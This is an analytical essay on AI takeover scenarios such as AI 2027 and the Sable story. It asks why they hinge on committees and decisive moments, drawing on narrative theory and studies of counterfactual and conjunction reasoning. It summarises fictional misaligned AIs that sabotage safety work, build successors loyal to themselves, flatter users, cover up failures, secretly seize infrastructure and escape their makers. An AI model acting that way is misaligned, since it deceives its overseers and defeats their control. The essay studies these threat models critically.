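# Protagonists and decisive moments in AI takeover scenarios

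## AI takeover scenarios and the question of who acts in them

An AI takeover scenario describes, step by step, how AI systems could gain power that humans cannot take back. Several appeared in 2025 and 2026, mostly from people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI under human control. They cover changes that would involve millions of people, such as the automation of office work and a race between states to build datacenters. Yet the outcome tends to depend on a small event, like a leaked memo or a committee vote.

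The best-known case is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. By October 2027 in the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI system that does AI research better than any human. The company's safety researchers have evidence, though only circumstantial, that Agent-4 is sabotaging the work meant to keep it in check, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which the researchers ask to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings that depend on the committee's decision. Nearly everyone is dead by the middle of 2030 if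 it carries on, while humans stay in control if it slows down.

AI 2027 makes the future depend on a meeting in October 2027, but much of what it forecasts before then happens without one. The job market for junior programmers falls into turmoil, and one in ten Americans comes to regard an AI as a close friend. Even in the ending where humans lose, Agent-4's successor gains most of its power by being useful, as officials talk to it for hours a day and come to rely on its advice. Either Kokotajlo and colleagues think the meeting matters more than all this, or the way they wrote the scenario put it at the center.

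### Misalignment, takeover and forecasts

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its developers meant to give it. Developers of current systems cannot write goals directly into a model. They train it by rewarding outputs that score well, and they have no reliable way to check what it has learned. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a written specification that includes honesty among other things, but most of the training rewards success at hard tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest, so the resulting system does whatever scored well in training.

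Misalignment comes in degrees. Agent-3, the previous model, flatters its users and covers up failures but has no plan against anyone. Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from the company's and works against the company, chiefly by trying to design a successor loyal to Agent-4. But it still needs people to trust it with that job, so misalignment alone does not amount to takeover, and a committee still has a decision to make.

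A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, offered as a best guess and not as entertainment. A best guess in this sense is the most likely single outcome, which can still be unlikely. *AI 2027* explains in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was its authors' modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). Their median estimates were somewhat later. The same distinction applies to whole scenarios. If the future could take 98 routes, one with a 3 percent chance and the other 97 with a 1 percent chance each, the 3 percent route is the best single guess but has a 97 percent chance of being wrong.

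### The main scenarios

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, its Chinese rival and their two governments, mostly month by month, as AI systems take over the work of AI research. The authors first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes an AI, U3, that automates its own company's research while commercial and geopolitical competition drowns out doubts about its alignment. U3 then secretly gains control of the company's infrastructure. Joshua Clymer does technical safety research at Redwood Research, and the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* presents his story as fictional but plausible.

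*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against building superhuman AI. Its middle part, titled "One Extinction Scenario" according to SuperSummary's study guide, tells a story in which a company, Galvanic, trains a reasoning model, Sable, that escapes its makers. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares caution that the story is just an example.

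AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

### Forecast or fiction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on AI 2027. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun (*forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, jasmi.news), he said he first encountered the difference between forecasting and storytelling at a workshop whose organizers asked participants to write short accounts of the future of AI. Some, including him, wrote timelines that began in the present and put dates on events. Others invented a character and narrated a day in her life in 2035.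 Kokotajlo says most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what will happen. He thinks most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly. He grants that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging, but maintains that the events remained the team's best guess.

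In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a critique written within months of AI 2027's publication, Gary Marcus calls the work effective fiction made to look like science. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that general AI is imminent, thinks it persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the techniques.

In his most quotable argument, Marcus supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, each with a 5 percent chance and each independent of the rest. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. This proves less than it seems to, because Marcus picked the 5 percent for illustration (at 50 percent each, the answer would be 1 in 256) and assumed independence for simplicity, although an AI that is superb at research would make several later steps more likely. Multiplying this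 way also gives a tiny probability to any sufficiently detailed account of the future, including one that turns out to be mostly right. Kokotajlo agrees with the general point, and told jasmi.news that the probability of literally this scenario is extremely small and that he expects broad similarities rather than a match.

Marcus also finds no causal mechanism in AI 2027 by which each AI system produces the next, and he thinks it hides this gap by changing the subject to politics. Instead of explaining how Agent-3 works, it shows the President and his advisers watching a briefing about Agent-3. If he is right, the officials are in the story partly to hide the missing explanation.

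He overstates the charge for Agent-3, because *AI 2027* does describe a mechanism, though a speculative one. A box in the web edition explains the main proposed advance, which lets a model pass long lists of numbers back to itself instead of written words and so might carry more than a thousand times as much information per step. The box cites a 2024 Meta paper that implements the idea, and acknowledges that no leading company is known to use it in its frontier models. The charge applies better to Agent-4, which arrives after "substantial algorithmic strides" that *AI 2027* does not describe.

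Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, by someone who also expects fast progress, recommends reading the work both as a scenario forecast and as speculative fiction from the milieu of the AI companies. The reviewer suspects that Kokotajlo and colleagues started with the arrival of superintelligence and reasoned backwards to a path that would get there. They deny this, saying that they began at the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and had no particular ending in mind.

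*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related objection to the Sable story. It faults Yudkowsky and Soares for arguing through parables and for giving a third of their book to a fictional AI. Kokotajlo's defense would not help them much, because they offer Sable as an illustration of an argument made elsewhere in the book, and an illustration can be apt without being anyone's best guess.

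Much of this dispute arises because Kokotajlo is talking about what the authors were trying to do, while Marcus is talking about what persuades the reader. A sincere forecast can still persuade readers through a thriller's devices. The authors' sincerity also doesn't settle whether those devices influenced what they forecast, which is the harder question and the one that matters for the committee scene.

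### Four terms, and a bus

Consider a village that loses its bus service.

An *actor type* is the kind of agent that a story shows acting: a named person, an office-holder, a committee, a company, a state, an AI system, or a population or market. For example, a local reporter could write that a village lost its bus service because of a named councillor, the transport committee, the bus company, or the villagers who stayed at home. These accounts might all be true of the same bus service.

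A *turning point* is an event that, according to the story, would have changed the outcome had it gone the other way. In the reporter's article, it is the committee's vote to end the subsidy. If the company was going to withdraw the bus the following spring regardless, the vote is still a turning point in the article, although it did not decide whether the bus was withdrawn.

A *branch point* is a turning point followed by two or more written continuations. The reporter would create one by printing two sketches of the village ten years later, one with the bus and one without.

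A *diffuse process* is a change produced by the small acts of many actors, none of whom decides on the result. For example, households in a village buy second cars one after another over fifteen years, and by the end the bus carries three passengers, although nobody wanted it gone.

*AI 2027* branches at the October meeting, where the actor is a committee and no one is named. In the Sable story, the actor at the turning point is a company, Galvanic. On their book's website, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the moment when Galvanic keeps going despite the warning signs "in a sense, the point of no return."

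### Why the decision-makers might be there

AI takeover scenarios may have protagonists and decisive moments because they are told as stories. Readers can follow a meeting more easily than ten thousand firms each handing slightly more work to software. Writers who want to be read may therefore focus on people making decisions, whatever they believe would cause a takeover.

Some authors admit to adjusting details for the reader. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that Plan A's AIs begin to improve themselves explosively soon after humans hand over certain powers in 2040 "just for narrative flow"; if the AIs asked to wait until 2100, he thinks people should let them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they picked an especially slow and comprehensible version from the plausible ones, and could have skipped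 most of the middle. Both admissions are about pace. To support the story-form explanation, we would need evidence that an author gave someone a decision, or made it weightier, for the sake of the plot.

Or the scenarios may simply reflect a belief that a few people will decide, as their premises suggest. In *AI 2027*, one company holds a fifth of the world's AI computing power, a small circle knows what its best system can do until the leak, and research advances by a year's worth every week. Under those conditions a committee could settle the matter, because hardly anyone else would have the knowledge or the time to act. Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen also make similar claims outside fiction. In Axios' *First look*, a news report of July 2026, they argue for slowing down in ordinary policy language, and the report quotes their call for a deal between the major powers.

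If scenario writers choose their actors based on what they believe about the world, the actors should change when those beliefs change. In one respect they have. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because several real companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. This changes how many companies act, but the actors are still companies.

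The remaining explanation is that presidents and company heads may fill these stories because the writers hope such people will read them. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the Plan A team moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off Washington policymakers. He also says Plan A's central conceit is that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. This makes Plan A in effect a set of instructions for American officials, who are left to work out their own part in it.

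This fits Plan A far better than AI 2027, which Kokotajlo's team says is neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI is betting on the general public, which it thinks might be ready to rise up against AI. If authors give their intended readers roles in their scenarios, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares should give ordinary people more to do than Kokotajlo's team does. But the actor at the turning point they single out is a company, which is slight evidence against the idea.

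All three explanations could be true of the same scene, so the finished text is poor evidence for choosing among them. Drafts would be better evidence. A committee vote in the earliest outline points to belief, one added when the prose was rewritten points to story form, and one added after comments from Washington points to the audience. Even an early outline needs care in the case of *AI 2027*, which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play roles such as president or company head. Someone playing the president will look for something to decide, so a decisive moment in the outline may come from the game format.

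## Why plots need agents and turning points

A tabletop exercise gives its players decisions to make, and writing a plot may similarly push an author to include decisions. How strongly it does so depends on what a plot must contain, which literary theorists disagree about. Some think a story has to follow someone who acts. Others think it needs only a sequence of events, and that storytellers and readers focus on people and their decisions out of habit.

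### Actions, hinges and choices

Many theories of plot go back to Aristotle's treatise on tragedy, written in the fourth century BC. In *Selected Readings from Aristotle's Poetics*, he ranks plot first among the parts of a tragedy and character second. He says a tragedy represents an action, and represents people mainly because someone has to perform it. By character he means whatever reveals a person's moral purpose, and he thinks a tragedy can do without it. So *AI 2027* can have a plot in his sense even though its Oversight Committee has no name or face and not much personality.

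Aristotle says the action of a plot has to be complete. It begins with something that need not follow from anything earlier, and it ends with something after which nothing further has to happen. Having a single hero does not make it one action, so he criticizes poets who told everything Heracles did and praises Homer for leaving out much of Odysseus's life. An incident belongs in the plot only if removing it would make a visible difference. Aristotle also limits a plot's length to what an audience can hold in memory. He compares an overlong plot to an animal a thousand miles long, which could not be beautiful because nobody could see all of it at once.

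Slow change is hard to make into a plot under the rules in Aristotle's Poetics. If a million households alter their habits over forty years, the story is too large to take in as a whole, much like Aristotle's example of an animal a thousand miles long. Any single household could also be removed without noticeably changing the story, so by Aristotle's test it isn't an essential part of the plot.

Aristotle also says that in the best tragedies, someone prosperous and well known falls into misery through a great error, not through wickedness. A committee that keeps using Agent-4 because it fears a Chinese rival fits this closely. But he was explaining how to write a good tragedy for the stage, which he expressly separates from narrative. He also accepts that episodic plots, whose incidents do not follow from one another, are plots, though he calls them the worst kind, so a writer can break his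 rules and still have a story.

In the 1960s several French critics looked for parts that all narratives share. Roland Barthes, in a 1966 essay, divided the events of a story into two kinds. Hinges open or close an alternative that affects how the story continues, so cutting one changes the story. The other events fill the time between hinges, and cutting them changes only how the story is told. In his example, the telephone rings while James Bond is on night duty. The ringing is a hinge because the story will go differently depending on whether Bond answers. Before he picks up the receiver he may cross the room and put down his cigarette, which is filler.

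An event's size does not determine whether it is a turning point in the plot. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo is a turning point. The turmoil in the job market for junior programmers directly affects far more people, but it is arguably filler, because the choice in October would be much the same without it. This doesn't mean Kokotajlo and colleagues think the job market is unimportant, but a reader may mistake an event's place in the plot for its importance in the world.

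In the same year, Claude Bremond treated a plot as a series of choices. Each begins with a possibility, such as an aim that a character might pursue. The character acts on it or does nothing, and an attempt either succeeds or fails. The committee in *AI 2027* could try to keep control by taking Agent-4 out of use. It may leave Agent-4 running instead, or it may make the attempt and either keep control or lose it anyway.

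Most writers follow one of these routes and create suspense by leaving the others to the reader's imagination. At a branch point, the author writes out more than one route, so the reader can see Bremond's unit on the page. *AI 2027* includes two of the three routes. It leaves out the one in which the committee does what the safety researchers ask and the attempt fails. That omission matters to anyone reading the scenario as a forecast, because with only two endings to compare, the committee's decision looks as if it settles everything.

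Barthes's test does not require anyone to decide. A storm that may or may not sink a ship opens an alternative as well as a captain's decision could. But writers tend to avoid settling a plot by luck. Aristotle wants each incident to follow from the ones before it, and he objects to endings in which a god arrives by stage machinery to resolve the plot. The literary theorist Richard Walsh writes in *Chance, Complexity and Narrative* (2024) that when an author of modern fiction uses chance to get out of a difficulty in the plot, it usually comes across as a flaw. A writer who needs an open alternative and wants to avoid settling it by luck will often give someone a decision. The decision-maker is there because of two preferences about what makes a plot good, but a story can have a plot without satisfying either.

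### Abbott's argument about outcomes that nobody produces

Some outcomes aren't decided by anyone, so a writer has no decision-maker to build the plot around. A traffic jam can form because each driver brakes for the car in front, although no driver wants a jam. Scientists call such a pattern emergent, meaning that it arises from many parts responding to their neighbors without anyone intending it.

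The literary scholar H. Porter Abbott thinks stories are bad at representing this kind of process, however well they are written. Abbott (2003) made this argument about natural selection in *Unnarratable knowledge*, and extended it to emergent behavior in general in a 2008 essay, "Narrative and Emergent Behavior". *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems*, a study of the novel *Jurassic Park*, sets out much of the later version.

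1. People are disposed to understand change over time through stories, and a story follows agents through a chain of linked events.
2. In an emergent process a great many agents share the causing, and none of them has a leading part in the outcome.
3. The outcome is a pattern, and a pattern is not an agent either.
4. A storyteller therefore has nobody to follow from the start of the process to its result, and will either misstate the process or supply a controller who was not there.

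Premises 2 and 3 describe two levels that are hard to connect. On the lower level, a reporter could follow one driver, who can say only that the car ahead slowed down. On the upper level, the reporter could accurately describe the jam moving backwards along the motorway, but no one is making it do so. Abbott calls the gap between the levels a "narrative blank". He uses the term "the narrative of centralized control" for a story that assumes some guiding entity, separate from the crowd, must be directing it.

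Biologists once assumed that a slime mold had such a controller. *Dictyostelium* lives as thousands of separate cells that gather into a single body when food runs short. Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the problem with Lee Segel in the late 1960s, recalled that biologists explained the gathering by a "pacemaker" cell that directed the others. The idea was wrong, and there was good evidence against it. But according to *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems*, it felt so natural to her colleagues that the question she had started with disappeared. This is only one case, and it concerns a scientific hypothesis, not a story. Biologists did eventually give up the pacemaker, so people can correct their tendency to assume a controller, if slowly.

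The habit of telling a story is harder to correct for with natural selection, which involves no agent or purpose, only differences in how many offspring survive, added up over populations and generations. *The Force of Fictions* (Walsh 2011), which summarizes the earlier essay, says that even Darwin and Richard Dawkins sometimes fall back on figures of speech that treat nature or the gene as an agent. Walsh adds that people don't feel that an account with no story in it explains anything. If so, a writer who refuses to supply a controller may not only bore readers but also make them feel that the cause is missing.

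Abbott's argument applies only where the outcome is emergent, and some crowds do have a leader. If computing power and knowledge are as concentrated as *AI 2027* assumes, the committee does control the outcome and belongs in the story. We need evidence about companies and computers, rather than a theory of narrative, to know whether they are that concentrated.

### Stories without a controller

The first premise is open to dispute. *Narrating Complexity* (Walsh and Stepney, 2018) brings together scholars of narrative and scientists who study complex systems. In an opening chapter, Walsh defines narrative as "the semiotic articulation of linear temporal sequence", meaning the use of signs, such as words or pictures, to put things in order along one line of time. He deliberately leaves agents and causes out of this definition. He counts a stage-by-stage account of a solar eclipse as a narrative,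 although nobody in it does anything.

On this view, narrative thinking adds both agency and causes to its material. The novelist E. M. Forster's example of a minimal story was that the king died and then the queen died, and most people who hear this suspect a connection. Barthes thought that narrative might depend on this tendency to mistake what follows an event for what the event caused.

If Walsh is right, a narrative does not need a controller, but it always brings in some degree of agency. He explains this tendency by evolution, since social animals benefit from guessing what others intend. His explanation is plausible, but he grants in *The Force of Fictions* that any description of the mind's actual processes at this level would be largely conjecture. Experiments on readers are a better guide to how strong the tendency is.

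Walsh and Stepney put more weight on a different limit, that a narrative has only one line. The parts of a complex system act at the same time and on one another. A narrator can trace a path through the system but cannot show the whole of it working. Adding branches does not help much. They point out that the film *Sliding Doors* follows two versions of a woman's life, but each version is still an ordinary sequence. The same is true of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

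Readers can misread a branched scenario in the same way that people often misread the butterfly effect. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a butterfly's wingbeat to illustrate how a tiny difference in starting conditions can lead to very different weather. People often retell this as a butterfly causing a storm, as though someone could trace a chain of consequences from one to the other. Walsh objects that the comparison is between two states of the whole atmosphere, and the butterfly is merely the difference between them. Similarly, the endings of *AI 2027* differ because the committee chose differently, but the choice didn't produce either ending by itself. It could matter only because OpenBrain had already built Agent-4 and DeepCent was already close behind.

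A writer can also narrate the upper level alone, as with the jam that creeps backwards, instead of misstating the process or inventing a controller. "Wages fell" and "the city emptied" tell a story in which nobody is in charge. The drawback, as Walsh (2018) describes it in *Sense and wonder*, is that an understanding focused on the emergent behavior disregards how the system produces it. A forecast written this way could correctly predict what happens without helping anyone prevent it.

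*The use of narrative to understand and respond to complexity* takes a more favorable view of narrative than Abbott does, at least for organizations. It describes narrative as often well suited to complicated workplaces, because a narrator can vary the pace and use anything from one person to an ensemble. An ensemble helps with the lower level, since readers can watch several people respond to one another, but readers still have to work out how those responses combine, which is the step Abbott says is missing.

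Ambrose Bierce ran into the problem in "One of the Missing", a short story about the American Civil War. A Union scout is hiding in a farm building when a bored Confederate artillery captain fires at some distant officers, misses them and brings the building down on him. Bierce tries to account for the coincidence by tracing the long history that put the captain at his gun. He adds more and more circumstances, notes that the slightest change in any of them might have altered the outcome, and then presents them all as the design of a higher power. Walsh reads the passage as ironic, undercutting the idea of providence. So a writer can see that the higher power is a fiction and still find no better way to present all the circumstances at once.

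Historians can write hundreds of pages about change that nobody decides and still find readers. The French historian Fernand Braudel's *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949), which became a classic, begins with mountains, coasts and climate, whose history is almost too slow to notice. It then turns to economies and societies, and leaves the Spanish king's battles and diplomacy to the third and last part. Braudel compared such events to foam on the tide.

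It is less clear whether Braudel did without an agent. The philosopher Paul Ricoeur argued that the book has a kind of plot in which the hero, the Mediterranean itself, gradually loses its central place in the world. *Narrating Complexity* treats description as an alternative to narrative that can suit systems better, and much of the first part of Braudel's book might also count as description under its definition.

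The British novelist Olaf Stapledon covered two billion years and eighteen human species in *Last and First Men* (1930), with hardly any individual characters. His actors are nations at first and then entire species, which flourish and die out. The book is strong evidence that a story can do without named people. But it still has agents of a sort, since its species have aims and make mistakes much as people do. Stapledon also included a meeting between individuals, in which an American and a Chinese negotiator come to terms on a Pacific island.

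In *The Great Derangement* (2016), the Indian novelist Amitav Ghosh argues that the serious modern novel hides climate change by concentrating on individuals. One of his examples is John Updike's review of *Cities of Salt*, Abdelrahman Munif's novel about the arrival of the oil industry in a desert kingdom. Updike thought the book was not enough like a novel because it dealt with people in the mass and lacked a sense of individual moral adventure. Ghosh replies that climate change is a collective predicament, so a form that excludes the collective will be bad at showing it. He finds older epics more open to crowds and nonhuman forces.

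Ghosh and Abbott would therefore expect different results from a better writer. If Ghosh is right, novelists could bring climate change into view by widening their focus. Abbott's argument implies that they would then face the blank between the many small causes and the large result. Braudel and Stapledon support Ghosh on the choice of characters, because each replaced individuals with something much larger. They are weaker evidence against Abbott, because a sea or a species can serve as a single agent whose fortunes the reader follows, which can hide the blank.

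### A cut in testing time, told twice

In an invented example, four rival AI companies each test a new model for 20 weeks before releasing it. One company finds some duplicated tests and shortens its next round by 15 percent, to 17 weeks, and the others match it so as not to fall behind. The same thing happens at every later release, with a different company going first each time. After eight cuts, 5.4 weeks of testing remain (20 × 0.85⁸ ≈ 5.4). The cuts get smaller as they go, from three weeks for the first to less than one for the eighth. Nobody chose 5.4 weeks, and anyone who had proposed it at the start would probably have been overruled.

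Suppose a writer turns this into a scene. The board of one company meets on a Thursday evening. The head of safety asks to keep the 20 weeks of testing, a director holds up a rival's press release, and the board votes five to four to cut testing to 5 weeks.

The second version ends in almost the same place and is much easier to remember, but in it testing shrinks because a board made a bad judgment. In the first version, testing shrinks because each company matches the others, and it would probably have shrunk under other managers too.

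The board version also changes who gets blamed. When four companies make eight cuts each, the blame is spread over 32 decisions, most of them small responses to what somebody else had done. In the board version, it falls on five directors, and perhaps on one in particular if the writer gives him the best speech.

For anyone who wants to act on the story, the most important difference between the two versions is the remedy each suggests. The board version suggests better directors, or a head of safety with a veto. Suppose one of the four companies in the first version had such a person, who blocked every cut after the fourth. By the eighth release, that company would be testing for 10.4 weeks while its rivals tested for 5.4. Its product would be safer, but each release would be delayed by five weeks, and the other three companies would have changed nothing. A minimum testing time for all four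 companies could work. A 12-week minimum would have stopped the decline at the fourth release.

The first version can also mislead. If a board did vote, blaming competitive pressure excuses the directors, and their company would have good reason to tell the story that way. Even where the pressure is real, somebody approved each of the 32 cuts and could have refused.

The first version is still a narrative, and it fits in a paragraph. The companies are its agents, and it moves from a beginning to an end without an invented controller. So Abbott's conclusion does not hold for every outcome that nobody chose. This is an easy case, though, because the same small step repeats and a single number is enough to track the result. It would not be enough if customers, regulators and changes in the quality of the tests all affected one another.

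The first version has no turning point. If the companies had skipped any one of the eight cuts, the testing period would have ended up at 6.4 weeks instead of 5.4, a small difference in a fall of nearly 15 weeks. Under Aristotle's removal test, each cut hardly belongs in the plot, even though the eight cuts together make up the whole plot.

### Requirement or convention

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "narrativity". In the handbook entry *Narrativity*, Abbott (2011) distinguishes a fixed sense, the quality that makes something a narrative, from a sense in which one story can have more narrativity than another.

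Plots need very little in the fixed sense. Walsh's definition requires a narrative to have an order in time, which a scenario forecast has once its events have dates. In practice, some kind of agent is nearly compulsory because language alone makes one hard to avoid. Even "the market fell" describes the market as doing something. But the agent can be a company, a species or a sea rather than a person, and it need not intend the outcome. Turning points are even less necessary, since the testing-time example has none.

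If narrativity is treated as a matter of degree, the board meeting has more of it than the eight cuts, because it puts the whole change into one action that an audience can take in at once and lets readers wonder how the vote will go. A writer who wants many readers has good reason to prefer it. On this view, the demand for a decisive moment is a strong convention, and a writer who breaks it will lose some readers' attention.

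*AI 2027* could have left out the decisive moment. OpenBrain could have come to depend on Agent-4 through many small permissions, each sensible by the previous week's standards, without a memo or a committee. The story would still have had dates and shown companies and states acting, though it would probably have been duller.

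## What characters and detail do to readers' judgement

Without the memo and the committee, *AI 2027* might have been duller, and readers might have drawn different conclusions from it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments on how people explain events and judge their likelihood. People readily attribute events to agents and their choices, and they often think an outcome more probable when they are given a cause for it. None of these experiments used a story about AI, so applying them to takeover scenarios requires some extrapolation.

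### Seeing people in moving shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes and told them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living things, nearly always people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

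Heider and Simmel then told 36 other students to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half said the fight was between two men over a woman. Students tended to call the large triangle a bully even when they thought the smaller shapes had started the trouble by teasing it. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

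Heider and Simmel animated the shapes to chase and hit one another, so their experiment shows that people see agents in movement that resembles a fight. It is weaker evidence about how people see movement in general.

Later researchers have found the same tendency. *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973) supported the original descriptions using the same film and adjective scales. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 new videos and showed them to 66 people, who also gave the shapes social meaning without being told to. Some people did this much more than others, and some videos prompted it more.

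The tendency also looks weaker when researchers count statements instead of whole reports. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024) showed a remade version of the film to 27 people on a screen and 26 in virtual reality. About half the statements in the first descriptions weren't social, such as a remark that the figures were spinning. That share fell to about a quarter when the experimenters encouraged viewers to imagine the shapes as people. So people can describe plain movement, but they need little encouragement to tell a story about characters instead.

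This matters for *AI 2027* because the scenario names almost no one. A critic who says that takeover stories depend on heroes and villains has to explain who the heroes and villains are in a scenario full of companies and offices. The shapes experiments suggest that a character doesn't need a name. Readers could easily treat OpenBrain as a character because the company has a rival, a secret and a plan.

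### Changing the ending in one's head

When a story ends badly, readers often imagine how it could have ended differently. In *The simulation heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) argue that people judge some probabilities by simulating events in their minds, and that they use similar simulations to compare what happened with what might have been. Kahneman and Tversky also studied which events people change when they imagine a different past.

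In their best-known story, a truck hits Mr. Jones's car at an intersection and kills him as he drives home from work. Some readers learned that he had taken an unusual route, and others that he had left work at an unusual time. When asked how the accident might have been avoided, readers tended to replace the unusual detail with the normal one. They did not suggest that he might have reached the intersection a few seconds earlier, although that would also have saved him.

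In a 1991 study, Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo gave readers a story about a man who gets home too late to save his wife after several delays. Most of the delays were outside his control, like an obstruction in the road, but he chose to stop at a bar. When readers imagined how the story could have ended differently, they mostly removed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. Psychologists call this the controllability effect.

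Later experiments also found that when people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they tend to change events that somebody could control. In two experiments reported in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, McCloy and Byrne (2000) found that people changed controllable actions more often when the actions seemed inappropriate. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) wrote stories in which one event caused a bad outcome and another made it possible, and varied which of these somebody could control. When only one event was controllable, participants imagined undoing that one more often, whether it was the cause or the enabling condition.

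The effect also depends on who imagines the alternative. In *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues report eight studies that compared readers with people who had lived through the events. Readers imagined avoiding the bad outcome by changing the protagonist's choice, while people who had made that choice themselves were more likely to change something about the problem they had faced.

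The committee vote in *AI 2027* is the kind of event that readers in these studies tended to imagine going differently. It is a choice within the committee's control, and the company's own safety researchers have warned against it. DeepCent is only two months behind, which also matters, but nobody in the room can change that. If the results carry over, most readers who wish for a better ending will imagine the committee voting differently. The members themselves might instead wish that DeepCent had been further behind.

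But readers who imagine undoing an event do not necessarily think it caused the outcome. David Mandel and Darrin Lehman tested this in 1996 with a version of the Jones story. People focused on what Jones could have done when asked how things might have turned out differently, but pointed to the other driver when asked for the cause. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* could blame the race between companies for the disaster and still think the remedy is a wiser committee.

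The question itself may account for part of the effect. "How could this have been avoided?" encourages readers to name a small change that fits in a sentence, such as "He could have skipped the bar." It is much harder to say briefly how ten thousand firms could each have relied a little less on software, even if readers think that this mattered more.

### Giving leaders the credit

James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich described a related habit in "The Romance of Leadership" (1985). They compared the attention that the press and academic researchers paid to leadership with the performance of businesses and the economy. They also ran experiments in which people read short accounts of a company's results and rated what had contributed to them. Readers rated the leader's contribution higher when sales had risen or fallen sharply than when they had changed little.

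The accounts of large changes contained no better evidence about the leader than the accounts of small ones. Readers seem to have assumed that a big result needs an important person behind it. That assumption is sometimes right, because good leaders can transform a company. Meindl and his colleagues showed only that people credit leaders without evidence of what the leaders did.

Takeover scenarios have about the largest outcomes a story can have. If the habit extends that far, readers will expect someone important to be responsible for the end of humanity, and a scenario that ends in a slow drift may seem incomplete to them. But Meindl's experiments used company sales figures, which are very different from human extinction, so they don't show whether readers make the same assumption there.

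### How a cause makes an outcome seem more likely

Detail affects readers in a different way, which is easier to measure because probability has rules. One of the simplest is that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which B happens, so the combination cannot be more probable than B alone. People who judge it more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether scenarios lead people, including professional forecasters, to commit this fallacy.

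In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered a similar one about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people.

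| Who judged | Outcome | Average estimate, outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate, cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30 percent drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Students | Deadly flood | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Adding a Russian invasion of Poland more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, although it narrowed the set of futures described. Adding a price rise to a fall in oil consumption had a smaller effect. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that this was because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. If they are right, a scenario will change readers' estimates most when it supplies a cause they would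 not have thought of.

That also suggests a more charitable explanation, which is that the forecasters in Istanbul who read about Poland may have noticed a real danger that the others had missed. If so, 0.14 percent was the worse estimate, and the scenario improved their judgement. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman themselves call such a difference between groups a conjunction "error" and reserve "fallacy" for cases where people compare the two possibilities directly.

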